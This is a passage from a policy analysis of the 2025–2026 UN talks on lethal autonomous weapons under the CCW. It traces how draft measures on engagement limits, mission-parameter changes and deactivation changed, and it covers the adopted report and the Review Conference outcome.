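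The chair suggested removing the number of engagements from the list of limits and keeping types of targets, duration and geographical scope. Denmark welcomed the deletion. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked to restore the reference to the number of engagements, and the ICRC mentioned that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request that morning.

The argument for deleting the number of engagements from the list was that "scale of operation" already covers it. Norway accepted this but thought the list was meant to give concrete guidance. The list also mentions duration and area, although scale covers those too. Limits on duration and area are no substitute for a limit on the number of engagements. A drone that can strike once every five minutes could make 12 strikes in an hour within a small area. With a cap of three strikes, it would have to stop after 15 minutes.

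Norway suggested limiting the number of engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required". This answers the earlier objection that a weapon that has reached its cap must ignore the next legitimate target. For example, a person could review the first three strikes and approve three more if a link is available, and the weapon would stop if not. Such a cap combines a limit set in advance with later human intervention, and its removal from the list was a substantive change.

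China wanted to cut the list further, keeping only the types of targets, because it found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting". In China's view, the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether it respects legal principles, which armies can meet in different ways on different battlefields. That is true of a single attack, but restricting the types of targets does not by itself limit how long a weapon searches or how far it travels while conditions change.

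### Who may change the mission parameters

By 1 September the rule on mission parameters barred "substantial" modifications unless a human executed or authorized them. This was clearer than the December draft, in which "human intervention" could have meant almost any involvement, but it still did not specify which human. Belgium gave the hypothetical example of a weapon that proposes a change to somebody working for the manufacturer, who then approves it. It wanted the text to require that the human be someone operating the system.

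Israel proposed to bar only modifications that would violate IHL. It argued that lawful updates may occur without human involvement during the operation, within legal and technical constraints that people set beforehand. Under this version, a weapon could widen its own search from tanks to all military vehicles, as long as the resulting attacks were lawful. But someone has to judge whether those attacks would be lawful, and the commander assessed only an attack on tanks. The chair's version at least required a person to look at the change before it took effect.

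China feared that the rule might lead to constant human control over the whole process. The United States saw practical and legal problems with it. The United Arab Emirates supported it as a way to preserve human control over substantial changes.

The rule is also only as strict as the parameters people set at the start. In the earlier example of a drone swarm whose target formation scattered, a commander might have authorized the swarm in advance to follow any tank within 20 km. The swarm could then hunt single tanks without changing its parameters. Broad initial parameters and a strict rule against changing them may leave people with less control than narrow parameters that an operator can adjust.

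### American and Chinese proposals on deactivation

On 1 September, delegates described the deactivation measure as now requiring that weapons can be deactivated or neutralized "in a timely manner". "Timely" seemed to apply to both deactivation and neutralization, which closed one gap in the December draft. But the wording still did not specify whether a person had to neutralize the weapon or a timer would be enough.

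The United States objected to "timely" because IHL does not impose abstract time limits on weapons. It preferred wording borrowed from the rule on remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. Under that wording, states would take measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralize or deactivate a weapon when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated. This would apply in a ceasefire, but not when civilians approach an enemy radar, because destroying the radar would still serve the military purpose.

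A second American proposal dealt with that case. It called for measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, "or otherwise to monitor and intervene", as necessary under the rules on attacks and to the extent feasible. The delegation offered it in response to Ireland's concern that much time may pass between human judgments and a weapon's effects. The proposal was broader than the chair's measure because it covered aborting one strike and changing a target as well as switching off the weapon. It also went beyond the American directive, which allows reviewers to approve some autonomous weapons that lack any means for people to intervene. The words "to the extent feasible" would probably have reconciled the proposal with the directive, because officials could have found a communications link infeasible for a particular weapon.

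China proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. It pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Under this proposal, developers would decide at the design stage whether a weapon needs these capabilities, but because the text says "and", a weapon that needs them would have both.

| Wording | When people or mechanisms must end the danger | Would a two-hour timer alone be enough? |
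|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | In a timely manner, but only if the state relies on deactivation | Yes |
| Chair's suggestions, 1 September 2026 | In a timely manner | Unclear |
| American proposal on neutralization | When the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Possibly, if nothing faster is feasible |
| American proposal on intervention | When the rules on attacks require it | Only if intervention is not feasible |
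| Chinese proposal | Not specified | Only if developers see no need for more |

India came up in that afternoon's discussion only when the American delegate mentioned it, believing it was India that had noted various ways to abort an autonomous weapon's operation. That observation fits the American wish for a wider set of measures, but it is little evidence of whether India would accept a duty to have any of them.

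Russia spoke the following week at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that human control over the functioning of these weapons was an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide the specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Because each state would choose its own form of control, a state could support human control and still field a weapon that accepts no commands.

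### No duty to report during the mission

The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, but it did not require a weapon to report to its commander while in use. People make incident reports after the event, so these reports can help to punish a crime or correct a fault before the next mission, but they cannot help anyone stop the strike that caused the incident.

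The draft also recommended understandable interfaces between people and machines. Such interfaces help operators interpret the information they receive, but a munition could have an excellent interface on its launcher and still send operators no information after launch.

A duty to deactivate a weapon in time implies that someone must learn of the problem, perhaps from an observer or a second aircraft. Under the December draft, a state did not have even this implied duty if it chose a self-acting mechanism instead. Delegates went through the measures again on 1 September without mentioning a duty to report during use. The American reference to monitoring came closest, but it did not specify who or what would send the information.

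Supervision therefore got less attention in these exchanges than stopping the weapon, although the experiments on supervision suggest that operators lose more time noticing a problem than acting on it. A text that requires a stop command but no reports would help operators act on a problem but not notice it.

### The last two days and the adopted report

At the end of the session on 1 September, the chair told delegates that they were "not in a very comfortable position". The revised draft followed on 3 September. Presenting it, the chair said that the package on control had to balance arguments from all sides, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. The draft no longer included a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and a softer verb risked weakening existing obligations.

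The chair described the changes to the measures as mainly stylistic. In the rule on parameters, "material" replaced "substantial", which the chair found unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem any clearer, since a weapon's software would still need a threshold. Another measure essentially repeated the language of the 2023 report, with some clarification. The transcript omits the letter of that subparagraph, but its place in the chair's list suggests that it is the one limiting targets, duration and area.

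Switzerland called the result a minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further dilution could upset the package. South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood. But the paragraphs on control went back to informal talks that evening, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

| Measure | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Chair's suggestions discussed on 1 September 2026 | Latest evidence before adoption |
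|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | In the list of limits | Kept | Probably kept on 3 September, in language close to the 2023 report |
| Number of engagements | In the list of limits | Deleted | The chair announced no reinstatement on 3 September |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human executes or authorizes it | "Material" change on 3 September; still in the text on 4 September |
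| Timely deactivation | Yes, "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | The weapon can be deactivated or neutralized in time | The chair announced no change of substance on 3 September |

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The chair's later summary confirms that the report kept the reversed phrase, in a requirement of "control and human judgment", and that it also describes how people exercise both and includes related measures. The statements around the adoption do not settle the final wording on duration, the number of engagements or deactivation, so the table records the drafts, not what states finally accepted.

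The adopted definition is also relevant to control after activation. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The chair explained, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design. A weapon can therefore still meet the definition when someone is watching it and can stop it. On a literal reading, a Patriot would remain covered even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also run in automatic mode.

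The chair also recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the weapon selects targets. The American directive makes a similar distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

EJIL: Talk! points out that the definition can include networks whose members change. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire, and the combination may be different an hour later. It is therefore not obvious what a commander must switch off to deactivate the system. Disabling a launcher stops it from firing, but the rest of the network might pass the target to another launcher.

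### Türkiye's understandings

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record the terms on which it would join the consensus. Its delegate had planned to deliver the statement upon the report's adoption but said that this would not be possible. Most of it limits what the text can later mean:

- The elements create no new legal obligations, and any "must" reflects only obligations that a state already has. Türkiye noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
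- References to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing IHL.
- They do not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.
- The rule on mission parameters does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorized earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation".

Navigation is uncontroversial, since flying round a storm does not change a drone's target. Self-protection is less clear, because it could include firing at whoever threatens the weapon as well as dodging a missile or releasing a decoy. If a commander authorized self-protection before launch, Türkiye's understanding would let the weapon fire on an attacker no human had selected, without a new human decision.

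Türkiye also held that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. One state's understanding does not bind the others, but this one shows how little the consensus committed a state that wanted to keep its freedom to design weapons. The Kargu-2's manufacturer is based in Türkiye.

Campaigners and journalists reacted to the report with a mix of disappointment and relief. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In the Spanish press, Morales wrote in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) that the text defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them. The Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), criticized the loss of phrases on human control and protection.

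### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended two steps for the Review Conference, where all parties review the convention. The parties would consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The report thus left open whether anyone would negotiate a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for them. By the day the report was adopted, more than 70 states supported the work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

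Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China hoped the mandate would be acceptable to everyone, and Britain hoped it would preserve the consensus. The convention's practice is to decide by consensus, so the supporters could not overrule the opposition, however many they were.

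The conference did not agree to start negotiations. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Ziegler described the outcome as a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). On 20 November the parties decided that the experts would continue drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They left it to the experts to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

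The wording on duration, engagements, parameters and deactivation may therefore change again before 2028. If the experts keep deciding by consensus, the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in November can also block a recommendation to make the document binding.
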